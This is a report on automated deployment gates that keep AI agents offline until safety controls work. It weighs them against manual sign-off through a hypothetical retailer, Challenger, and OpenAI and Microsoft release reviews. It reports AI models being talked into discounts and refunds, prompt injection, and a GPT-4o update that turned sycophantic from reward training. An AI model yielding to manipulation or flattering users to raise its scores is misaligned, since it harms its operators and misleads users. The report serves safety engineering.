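# Automated gates that block AI agents from deployment unless safety controls are active

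## What a deployment gate for AI agents is

A deployment gate is an automated check that keeps software out of service until it meets stated conditions. For ordinary software, the conditions are mostly that the new version builds and passes tests showing that existing features still work. A gate for an AI agent also requires evidence that the mechanisms meant to limit the agent are on and working when it starts to serve real people. Without that evidence, the gate blocks the launch, even if this delays the planned date.

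An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a database search, an email account or a payment service. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, selects a tool, runs it, updates its record of the current state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or declines to continue. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce incorrect text, an agent that makes a mistake may already have sent a payment.

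A safety control is a mechanism outside the model's own judgement that limits, checks, records or stops what the agent does. It has to be outside because language models do not reliably tell commands from data. A model can follow instructions contained in a customer's message or a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, concludes that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. AWS sells a product built on that premise, but *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) reaches the same view about agents that operate laboratory instruments. It argues that a constraint written in a prompt is not an enforceable boundary, because the model may misread or misapply it. A line in the prompt that tells an agent never to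 refund more than $200 is therefore not a safety control in this sense.

### One release, from change to live service

This report uses a hypothetical example throughout. A retailer plans to launch a customer-service agent in the week before Black Friday. The agent answers customers, issues refunds and creates discount codes.

Suppose a developer rewords the agent's instructions so that it can refund a late parcel without asking for a photograph. When she submits the change, the deployment pipeline (the automated steps that build, test and release software) packages the exact model version, the instructions, the list of tools and their permissions, and runs its tests. It then installs the package in staging, a copy of the live environment with dummy customers and money, where engineers try it on complete conversations. The gate comes before the last step, in which the platform starts the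 new version in production and sends it real customers, so the agent can pay out real refunds.

This release changed only some English sentences, not conventional program code. Such edits alone can change what an agent does, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to treat an edited prompt like any other change to a live system.

### The five controls, and launch day without them

The retailer requires five controls:

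- an input and output filter, which screens what customers send and what the agent replies;
- a refund cap of $200, which a service in front of the payment system enforces, outside the model;
- an action log, which records every tool call;
- a monitor, which alerts a person when the pattern of actions looks wrong;
- a stop switch, which cuts the agent off from its tools at once.

Any of these controls can be missing on launch day for an ordinary reason, such as someone turning the cap off for a load test or the password for the logging service expiring.

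Without the filter, customers receive the agent's mistakes as statements from the retailer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy, and Moffatt sued and won. The case is described in a University of Sydney (2026) article about pricing errors by an AI agent at the supermarket chain Woolworths. A filter that looks for abuse and leaked card numbers would miss a polite but false statement about fares, so the retailer's filter has to compare statements about price and policy with the retailer's own records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assume in their threat model that attackers can get past content filters on the agent's input, which is a good reason to have the other four controls.

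A 2025 experiment came close to testing the refund cap directly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and set its own prices. Staff persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced a plan to end them, but it was offering them again within days.

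Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models ran the shop and another AI agent supervised the shopkeeper as its chief executive. After the supervisor arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. These figures are a poor guide to how often a retailer's agent would give in today, because the customers were staff amusing themselves, better prompts eventually reduced the unwise discounts, and models have since improved. But they are decent evidence that a second model with the same weaknesses cannot replace a hard limit.

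A missing log is easy to overlook because it does no harm at the time. The problem appears later, for example when the finance team asks why refunds doubled over the weekend and nobody can match the payouts to conversations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which includes a readiness checklist for organisations, calls it impossible to debug failures after deployment without systematic logging. That slightly overstates the case, since the payment system also keeps records, but those records would show a refund without the customer's message that led to it. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

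The monitor is there to catch losses that the cap allows. Four hundred refunds of $190 each break no rule, but together they cost the retailer $76,000. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total under a budget, but only within a single session, so a fraudster could reset the total by opening a new chat for each claim. The monitor, not the agent, therefore has to count refunds across all conversations. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) hold in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that monitoring must run independently of the agent and must not rely on the agent's own reports.

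Whoever answers the monitor's alerts needs a stop switch. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that such a switch can revoke the agent's credentials, block its network access, freeze its queue of pending work, or shut down the machines it runs on. They also recommend regular drills. Without a switch, the person on call can only take down the retailer's whole help page or wait for engineers to build another release while the refunds continue.

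None of the five controls caps the value of a discount code. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a case, known from a social media post, in which a customer of a small UK business reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount. The chatbot produced a working code, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. The retailer's filter might catch such a promise, and its monitor might catch the code. The gate would pass the release regardless, because it tests only the controls that people put on its list.

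### Deployment gate, action check, human approval

People use the word "gate" loosely and often conflate three mechanisms. A deployment gate controls whether a release may enter service, and it runs before the release serves any customers. An action check controls whether a single action may go ahead. When the retailer's agent requests a $340 refund from the payment system, the action check blocks it because the amount exceeds the cap. This check may run thousands of times on a busy day. Human approval can be part of either mechanism, since a manager may sign off on the release or a supervisor may allow the $340 refund.

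AWS's product is a clear example of an action check, although AWS calls the checkpoint a gateway. It sits between the agent and its tools and evaluates each call against written policies. AWS explains that once an engineer associates a policy with the gateway, the gateway blocks everything the policies do not expressly allow. This works only if someone makes that association and the agent's calls go through the gateway. The paper on scientific facilities describes a similar gap. A lock that keeps two users from moving an instrument at once does not stop programs that connect directly to the instrument's control system, unless engineers enforce the lock there too. Even a well-written action check can therefore fail to stop anything, and the deployment gate exists to detect this before launch. The gate does not control refunds that the agent issues after passing it, so a retailer needs both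 the gate and the action check.

AWS sees a lasting role for human approval of critical operations, but says that relying on it as the main control can lead to approval fatigue. According to Casper and colleagues, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity raised the same concern in submissions to the US standards agency NIST, warning that users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve without scrutiny. Under the checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, organisations determine beforehand which of an agent's decisions a person reviews before execution, which a person reviews afterwards, and which the agent takes alone.

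Published designs for deployment gates often include human review. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents, defines the gate as a function that takes test verdicts and a measure of test coverage, and returns deploy, block or manual review. Inconclusive results go to a person, since teams may prefer that to blocking every such release. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets thresholds for a similar scheme. An agent may be deployed if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tasks, and is blocked if it passes less than 80%. An authorised operator decides the cases in between.

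A middle band is reasonable there, because both designs measure how well an agent behaves, and an agent can behave differently on two runs of the same test. Whether the retailer's cap refuses a $250 refund is another sort of question. It has a yes-or-no answer, and the answer should be the same every time. (The filter is the awkward one of the five. If it is itself a model, it will let some things through, and the retailer has to decide how many are too many.)

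### How the gate decides

When a gate cannot complete its check, it either blocks the release (fails closed) or allows it (fails open). For example, if the logging service times out during the check, a gate that fails closed keeps the agent offline, even though the log may be fine. *SAGE* (2026), a design for controlling high-impact AI systems, states the fail-closed rule this way: "Any failure leaves the candidate offline".

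Policy as code means that a team writes its release rules in a form that a program can evaluate, rather than in a document that people interpret. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, notes that teams can then version and test the rules like any other code, and that evidence for auditors accumulates as a by-product. It adds that the programs evaluating these rules work best with clear yes-or-no conditions.

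Code can still misstate a rule. *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's guide to its policy language, gives an example where refunds of $500 or less should be allowed. The example's policy allows only amounts below $500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500. This mistake errs on the safe side, but a sample test elsewhere in AWS's documentation, which requests a $750 refund and expects a denial, would not catch this kind of error.

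For the retailer's release the gate goes through five steps.

1. **Read the release.** The gate opens the release manifest, a machine-readable record of the exact model, prompt, tools, permissions and controls in this version.
2. **Collect evidence.** A control counts as active if its configuration matches the requirement, it lies in the path of the agent's actions, and it passes a test of its function. The gate reads the settings, requests a $250 refund on a dummy order, and triggers a test alert to see whether a person receives it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would have the agent's own software test its policies, logging and network limits at start-up and issue a signed record of the result.
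3. **Apply the rule.** The retailer's rule is short: all five controls must be active.
4. **Allow or refuse.** The pipeline goes on to production, or it stops.
5. **Record the decision**, with the evidence behind it and the version of the rule that the gate applied.

Suppose four of the five controls pass, but the $250 refund goes through even though the manifest lists the refund cap as enabled. An engineer had set the cap to record breaches without blocking them during last week's load test, and nobody set it back. The gate refuses the release and records the refund cap as the reason. After the engineer restores the setting and resubmits, the gate starts over from the first step with all five controls. *SAGE* similarly revokes an approved release's permission to run after a material change, and requires a new evaluation and new signatures for the changed version.

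## Why manual sign-off weakens under a deadline

In manual sign-off, a named person or committee approves a release before it enters service. Suppose the retailer used manual sign-off instead of a gate for the same release, whose refund cap still records breaches but doesn't block them. It is Thursday afternoon in the week before Black Friday, and the agent is due to start answering customers that evening.

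### What the approver sees

The product manager, who has promised the launch to the commercial director, requests approval from the head of customer operations. Her ticket includes a one-page summary with a description of what changed, a link to the test results, a rollback plan, and a list of the five controls, each marked "enabled".

He can judge whether the new instructions match the refund policy and see that the tests ran, but he cannot tell whether the cap works, because "enabled" can describe either a cap that blocks refunds or one that only records them. To find out, he would have to open staging, create a dummy order, request a $250 refund and check that it is blocked. He may not have access to staging, and the engineer who could run the check for him is busy with the launch. So when he signs, he is mostly trusting the people who filled in the ticket.

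A reviewer can approve a release with one click, but to refuse it they have to write a reason, call the product manager and probably meet with the commercial director, who will ask what is wrong with a release whose ticket lists every control as enabled. Even if they are right to refuse, their colleagues will see the delay but not the loss it prevented.

Adding more levels of review doesn't necessarily help, because each level tends to see less than the one below. NASA had a four-tier review before every space shuttle flight, open to all and deliberately adversarial. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) draws on her ten-year study of the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger to describe how the evidence shrank as it moved up the tiers. Engineers at the lowest tier brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. At the top tier, the same material filled two pages, took ten minutes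 and no longer included the contradictory data.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident then made a similar mistake. It had three months and relied on government investigators, who carried out 160 interviews and briefed the commissioners on what mattered, losing much of the context. The commission reported that a NASA technician had called the design of the booster rockets "unacceptable" in 1977. In the memo, which Vaughan found in the archive, the technician had written that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable, and he had listed changes that would fix it. The commissioners were trying hard to find out what had happened, but they were working from second-hand summaries under a short deadline, and they reversed the meaning of a key document.

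### Why a holiday launch is a hard case

Many launches can slip by a week with little harm, but Black Friday has a fixed date, and Orosz (2023), in *Code Freezes*, writes that most online shops take their biggest daily revenues of the year that week. Monllos (2025) suggests that Black Friday and Cyber Monday may keep losing importance as the holiday shopping season shifts. But a retailer that hired fewer temporary staff because it expected an agent to answer customers still has a fixed deadline.

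The review also comes last, so earlier delays shorten it. If the developers finish three days late and the launch date doesn't change, the approver has three fewer days to review.

Firms also set change freezes, periods when they stop putting new software into service. Retailers do this to keep their sites stable when an outage would cost the most, and to let engineers take a holiday. Most retailers have historically started the freeze about a month before Thanksgiving and kept it in place for the rest of the season, according to *6 code freeze best practices for the holiday season*, a 2021 guide from the software vendor Quantum Metric.

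Their suppliers also freeze changes, and some publish the dates. Athos Commerce's *Black Friday and Cyber Monday (BFCM)* gave the e-commerce supplier's customers until 3 November 2025 to take new site projects live. Normal operations resumed on 6 January 2026, after a brief break in the freeze in December for critical updates only. For 2026, the company's *Black Friday Cyber Monday What to Know About Our Code Freeze* sets the go-live deadline at 5 November. Marigold's *Important Dates and Information* rules out planned releases on that supplier's products from 3 November 2025 to 4 January 2026, with a tightly controlled review for critical changes.

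Practice at large technology companies varies more. According to Orosz, Amazon marks some days as restricted, when its pipelines automatically block deployments unless a director approves. On blocked days, which Amazon usually announces at short notice during an outage or similar event, a vice-president must approve. This is already an automated deployment gate, but it checks the date rather than the state of any control. Uber used to freeze changes in the week before Thanksgiving and again from mid-December to early January. Some firms, including one major e-commerce platform, have no freeze.

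The hypothetical retailer freezes releases later than most, from the Saturday before Black Friday until the first Monday in January. If the approver sends the release back on Thursday afternoon, the engineers have one working day to repair the cap and resubmit. If they need until Monday, the agent's release is delayed by six weeks. Someone more senior would have to sign an exception, and that person would face the same pressure.

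A freeze can also make the days before it more dangerous, because teams may rush to get changes in, a drawback Orosz lists. Home of Direct Commerce's *LaunchDarkly warns of surge in risky software releases ahead of Black Friday* reports that 40% of software teams surveyed by LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for managing releases, admitted deploying risky or untested changes under pressure. The survey is self-reported and comes from a vendor, so it is weak evidence of how often teams do this. If the cap fails in service on Black Friday itself, repairing it means making a change during the freeze. Tim Erlin of the security firm Tripwire argued in Information Security Buzz that security should be an exception to retail freezes. The suppliers' rules above allow critical changes, so this is a smaller worry than the rush before the freeze.

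A firm can instead soften the freeze. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Meta at first blocked every change during high-risk periods, and engineers objected that some of their changes could not hurt users. It then asked experts to name the risky parts of the code, and later switched to a statistical model that scores each change, partly on whether its files had caused outages before, and blocks only the riskiest. With the same number of changes blocked, the experts' lists would have caught 38% of past outages and the model about 61%.

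In Meta's winter 2023 freeze, the model stopped 16% of changes, and engineers got 5.7% of all changes through by giving a reason. Meta put 42% more changes into its code than in the previous winter and had 52% fewer outages. The comparison covers two winters at one company and has no control group, so the model may not explain the whole drop in outages. It still suggests that a freeze need not stop every change, but a new agent that pays out money would be a poor candidate for a waiver.

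### What the approver compares

A sensible person can sign a release that his employer would want him to refuse. Suppose that launching with the faulty cap carries a 2% chance of a $5 million loss, because a fraud ring might find the weakness over the holiday weekend. Suppose also that waiting until January costs $60,000, mostly in wages for temporary staff who answer customers in the agent's place. The expected loss from launching is $100,000, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the retailer should wait.

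If the approver refuses, he takes all the blame for the delay because his name is on the refusal. If he signs and the loss happens, he takes a fifth of the blame and shares the rest with the product manager, the fraud team and the engineer who changed the setting. He signs because he is weighing $60,000 for the delay against $20,000 for his share of the loss.

| | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of launching |
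|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Approver | $60,000 | $20,000 |

Let *p* be the probability of the loss, *L* its size, *D* the cost of delay and *s* the approver's share of the loss. The retailer should wait when *pL* > *D*, but the approver signs when *spL* < *D*. The approver therefore signs when the retailer should wait if *pL* is between *D* and *D*/*s*, which here is between $60,000 and $300,000. For a $5 million loss, that means any probability between 1.2% and 6%. Below 1.2% the retailer would also want to launch, and above 6% the approver would also refuse.

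The example assumes that the retailer cares only about average outcomes, that waiting removes the whole risk, and that the only options are a full launch and a delay until January. The last assumption is the weakest, because the retailer could launch the agent with its refund tool switched off, which might well be better than either option. The shares represent blame, bonuses and reputation, and the figure of one-fifth is invented.

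The approver would refuse to sign if he were held responsible for more than 60% of the loss or less than a third of the delay's cost. He would also refuse if the delay cost under $20,000, which is a good reason to hold the review two weeks earlier, while a later slot is still available. If the delay cost the retailer more than $100,000, signing would be correct. An approver who expects to lose his job after any accident may be too cautious and hold back releases that the retailer ought to launch.

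Better incentives don't help an approver who underestimates the risk. If he reads "enabled" and puts the chance of the loss at 0.5%, his estimate of the firm's expected loss is $25,000, and he would sign even if he owned the company.

### How a known fault becomes acceptable

The arithmetic describes someone who knows the risk and signs anyway, and the presidential commission described the Challenger launch decision in much the same way. The night before the launch, NASA managers decided to go ahead over the objections of engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, who were worried about how cold would affect the rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The O-rings failed at launch, hot gas burned through, and the shuttle disintegrated after 73 seconds. The commission's report portrayed managers who, under extraordinary schedule pressure, knowingly took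 a chance and broke internal rules to launch on time.

Vaughan began by studying the case as misconduct but dropped that hypothesis in the thirteenth month. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of archived NASA documents, about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts from the official investigation, and her own interviews. She checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that people had followed the rules. For instance, the commissioners had been angry that a manager kept waiving a "launch constraint" on the boosters. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before flight, and a waiver was the signed record that allowed an exception after that review.

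Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and repeatedly found the same sequence. Seals came back from a flight damaged. Engineers treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next mission returned safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting somewhat more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Managers and engineers went through it together, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves drawn up the charts that justified earlier launches.

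In her account, schedule pressure had its effect years before the eve of the Challenger launch. Budget cuts had made efficiency NASA's measure of success, and NASA kept putting off a permanent repair to the seals to work on problems with obvious financial costs. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because a booster sank if its parachute failed, and losing one was expensive. Eroding seals had no serious economic consequences. NASA was also able to postpone launches. It delayed Challenger three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times, and the engineers who objected to the last launch had earlier won a two-month delay, so the deadline did not simply frighten people into silence.

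The retailer's approver could also come to accept missing controls, even without feeling rushed. He might approve an autumn release while the action log is down and see no harm. If each such release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, he has an 82% chance of approving ten without any serious harm. By November he would have what looks like good evidence that restoring a missing control can wait.

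This study of one organisation and one disaster shows how a formal review can pass a known fault while everyone follows procedure, but it can't show how often that happens. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who fought hardest against the launch, disliked the explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured people at work as free to move within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from overload, so practice drifts towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that is until someone crosses it. This is a model, not a measurement, and it fits almost any accident after the fact. Its practical advice is more useful, which is to make the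 boundary visible to the people near it. For example, a test refund of $250 shows whether the refund cap is working, which a ticket listing the cap as enabled cannot do.

### The record of approval boards

Many firms send changes to their IT systems to a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects them. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, draws on DORA's 2019 survey and reports that approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team slowed delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in service. It did find support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, with a higher risk of failure. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, alongside automated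 tests.

The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reached a similar conclusion from earlier research. In a passage that the software vendor Kosli quotes, it reports that external approval had "no correlation with change fail rate". Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate research project that also found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures. But the project found that *effective* change management had some of its strongest correlations with availability, so these findings don't make much of a case for abolishing review.

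These survey results have limits. Respondents report on their own teams and may misjudge how often changes fail. The findings are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a firm with fragile systems has more reason to set up an approval board. DORA observes that organisations often react to instability by adding approvals. Finding no evidence of a benefit also doesn't show that there is none. The surveys compare kinds of approval but don't measure the effect of a deadline.

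*Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, analyses more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 68,000 were major changes, and 3.8% of these caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards give much assurance, and thought that many may act more as "flight control", coordinating changes.

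That seems right to me only in part, because a high approval rate is ambiguous.

 Teams may repair or withdraw weak proposals before the board meets, and major changes fail more often partly because they are complex.

A hurried review is not necessarily a bad one. In the FCA's data, firms made over 33,000 emergency changes and sped up some of the usual checks, yet only 1.5% of the changes caused a new incident. The FCA suggests that an incident may already have been open for the problem being fixed, or that people may take more care in an emergency. An emergency repair also differs from a product launch, because the people rushing it want to make the system safe again, and nobody has announced it to customers.

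### Approval fatigue

Repetition, like deadlines, makes reviews less thorough. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

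The same article reports a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making that checker the default at the time. The testers also had less to lose than if they had been working on their own projects.

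These are approvals of single actions rather than releases, and the experiment varied the number of prompts, not the time available. There is slight evidence that release reviews might go better. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and a release ticket is more like a plan than like one of a long series of requests to run a command.

Meta's records show a similar pattern. Mockus and colleagues report that during a three-day freeze in July 2023, engineers escalated 1.0% of all changes for approval, and only 0.28% got it. Those reviewers saw a small, selected set of risky changes, and a refusal delayed the engineer by three days at most. By contrast, the average firm in the FCA's sample made over 2,000 major changes in the year, or about 45 a week, and a board that looked at all of them would have little time for each.

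### What people notice that rules miss

The case for keeping a person in the review is that people notice risks nobody wrote a rule for. The day before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, a manager at Thiokol, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F by morning. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, he recalls that he was immediately very worried about the seals. No shuttle had launched in such cold, and the engineers linked it to the seals within hours.

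The Challenger launch review failed to act on what the engineers had noticed. They did not have enough data to persuade the managers that it was unsafe to fly, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. There is nearly always little data on a new risk. If objectors have to prove danger and the launch goes ahead by default, the people with the most valuable objections will usually be overruled.

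Even sources that favour automation include a role for human judgement. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. DORA recommends that boards stop checking individual changes and instead advise on decisions such as whether reaching the market sooner is worth the business risk. The FCA found that firms with fewer failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge, and that firms with governance arrangements in place for more than a year had fewer incidents.

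At the retailer, the head of customer operations might read the new instructions and ask what stops the agent from handing out an 80% discount code. A gate that tests only the five controls would miss this gap. He is more likely to think of the question if he hasn't spent the afternoon trying to find out whether the refund cap is on. He has no data on how likely the problem is, so he can hold the release only if the retailer lets him do so without proof.

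## AI releases in which review was rushed, overruled or skipped

Three releases by OpenAI and its partner Microsoft show how reviews of AI systems can fail. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board had reviewed the test. In 2024 OpenAI fitted the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In 2025 OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o through its usual review and launched it even though some testers thought the model felt slightly off. All three were search or chat products rather than agents that pay out money, so they are better evidence about reviews than about controls such as a refund cap.

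### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reaches one must have a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through this process.

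Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described a failure of the process to the New York Times (Roose, 2024). He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft started the tests without the board's approval, and that the board learned of them through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users but did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

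Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this. He said that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. After the article was published, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that Bing "did run a small flight" that included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although approval came later. Copies of the article's early version, such as the NZ Herald's, contain only the denial.

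Microsoft has therefore confirmed which model it used and that the review was missing. Shaw's quoted statement doesn't address what the board did after the complaints, which Kokotajlo knew only second-hand. The complaints are also hard to attribute to GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the odd behaviour of Bing's chatbot months before it made headlines in February 2023, but Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on earlier models.

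None of these accounts mentions a deadline for the Indian test, so it would be a guess to say that time pressure caused the missing review. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI, but his accusation was general, and Microsoft ran this test.

An automated gate could have caught the missing approval. The gate looks for a signed approval that names this model, finds none and stops the release, without needing any opinion about GPT-4. It would still have had to meet three conditions, and the case suggests that none of them is automatic:

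- The gate has to cover small trials. A "flight" is a test on a fraction of users, and a gate that runs only before a full launch would never see it, though the people in the trial get real answers.
- The gate has to know which model is in the release. In 2024 Microsoft needed "more research" to establish that a test from 2022 had involved an OpenAI model. An accurate release manifest would have settled the question in minutes.
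- The gate has to know whose approval counts. Shaw credited the approval of early 2023 to a predecessor of the board, while Microsoft's summit response dates the joint board's processes to 2021.

Even a working gate might only have delayed the test, since approval came later. Nobody has shown what the board would have found if it had done its review before the test.

### Approvals that nobody could produce

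OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test by chance, according to a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which Readwise reposted. At a meeting in December 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the forthcoming GPT-4. As one director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefings.

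Another director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents behind Altman's assurance. She learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, which let users train the model further for their own tasks and deployed it as a personal assistant. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives a matching count, reporting that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements when it had approved one.

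Toner asked for the record of an approval instead of accepting someone's word for it, a check that a gate performs automatically.

A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo. The New Yorker cites memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the memos, Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model didn't need safety approval, citing the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told the magazine the matter was "not a big deal".

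Murati has since testified about what may be the same episode. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, whose own company competes with OpenAI. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, and the New Yorker's reporters found no conclusive evidence in the memos. The accounts agree on the main point, but they come from one side of the dispute.

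A gate would largely prevent such a quarrel. If the release rules accept an exemption only as a signed record that names the model, Murati doesn't have to message the lawyer to ask whether he granted one. A chief executive could still order the engineers to remove the check, but someone would have to change the rule, and that change would leave a record.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. In a report on the tests that July, The Washington Post said the framework called for human evaluators, including trained biologists, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough.

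Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. The testers then compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

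OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI also committed to allowing more time in future. A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Post that one week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat the experience.

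The same representative said his team had rehearsed the tests a few weeks ahead and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads a scorecard of the risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. In April, he said, he agreed with the leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

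The time pressure is much better documented here than in the Indian case, because OpenAI's representative confirmed it. The damage is less clear, since employees expected the model to pass and the Post doesn't describe any danger that the tests missed. The Post also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work aimed at meeting a shipping date, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because he had resigned in February and wasn't there for this launch. Members of the U.S. Senate cited the Post's report in a letter to OpenAI and asked whether government agencies could test the company's next model before release.

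A gate that checks for a passing result on every required test would have let GPT-4o through, because OpenAI says the team completed the tests. OpenAI could also have required, for example, five working days between the last result and the launch, to give the advisers time to read the scorecard. A program can easily check that the days have passed, but not that the advisers used them to read it.

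The fallback plan was probably more useful than a waiting period. Because a tested older version was ready to launch the same day, OpenAI's reviewers could have turned down the new model without cancelling the party. The plan protected only against dangers that a hurried test could reveal, but the retailer could still copy it by running a version of its agent without the refund tool through the gate a week early. If the full version then fails, the pipeline installs the limited one.

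### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that the update had gone through, which had four main parts:

- automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, covering skills such as mathematics and coding as well as personality;
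- spot checks, in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved;
- safety evaluations, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with harm by malicious users;
- a small A/B test, in which a few users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in this process, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. It measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

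The fault came from training, in which OpenAI partly uses reward signals, or scores that the model learns to raise. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up clicks, among other measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get them. A model that flatters people would probably do well on such a test.

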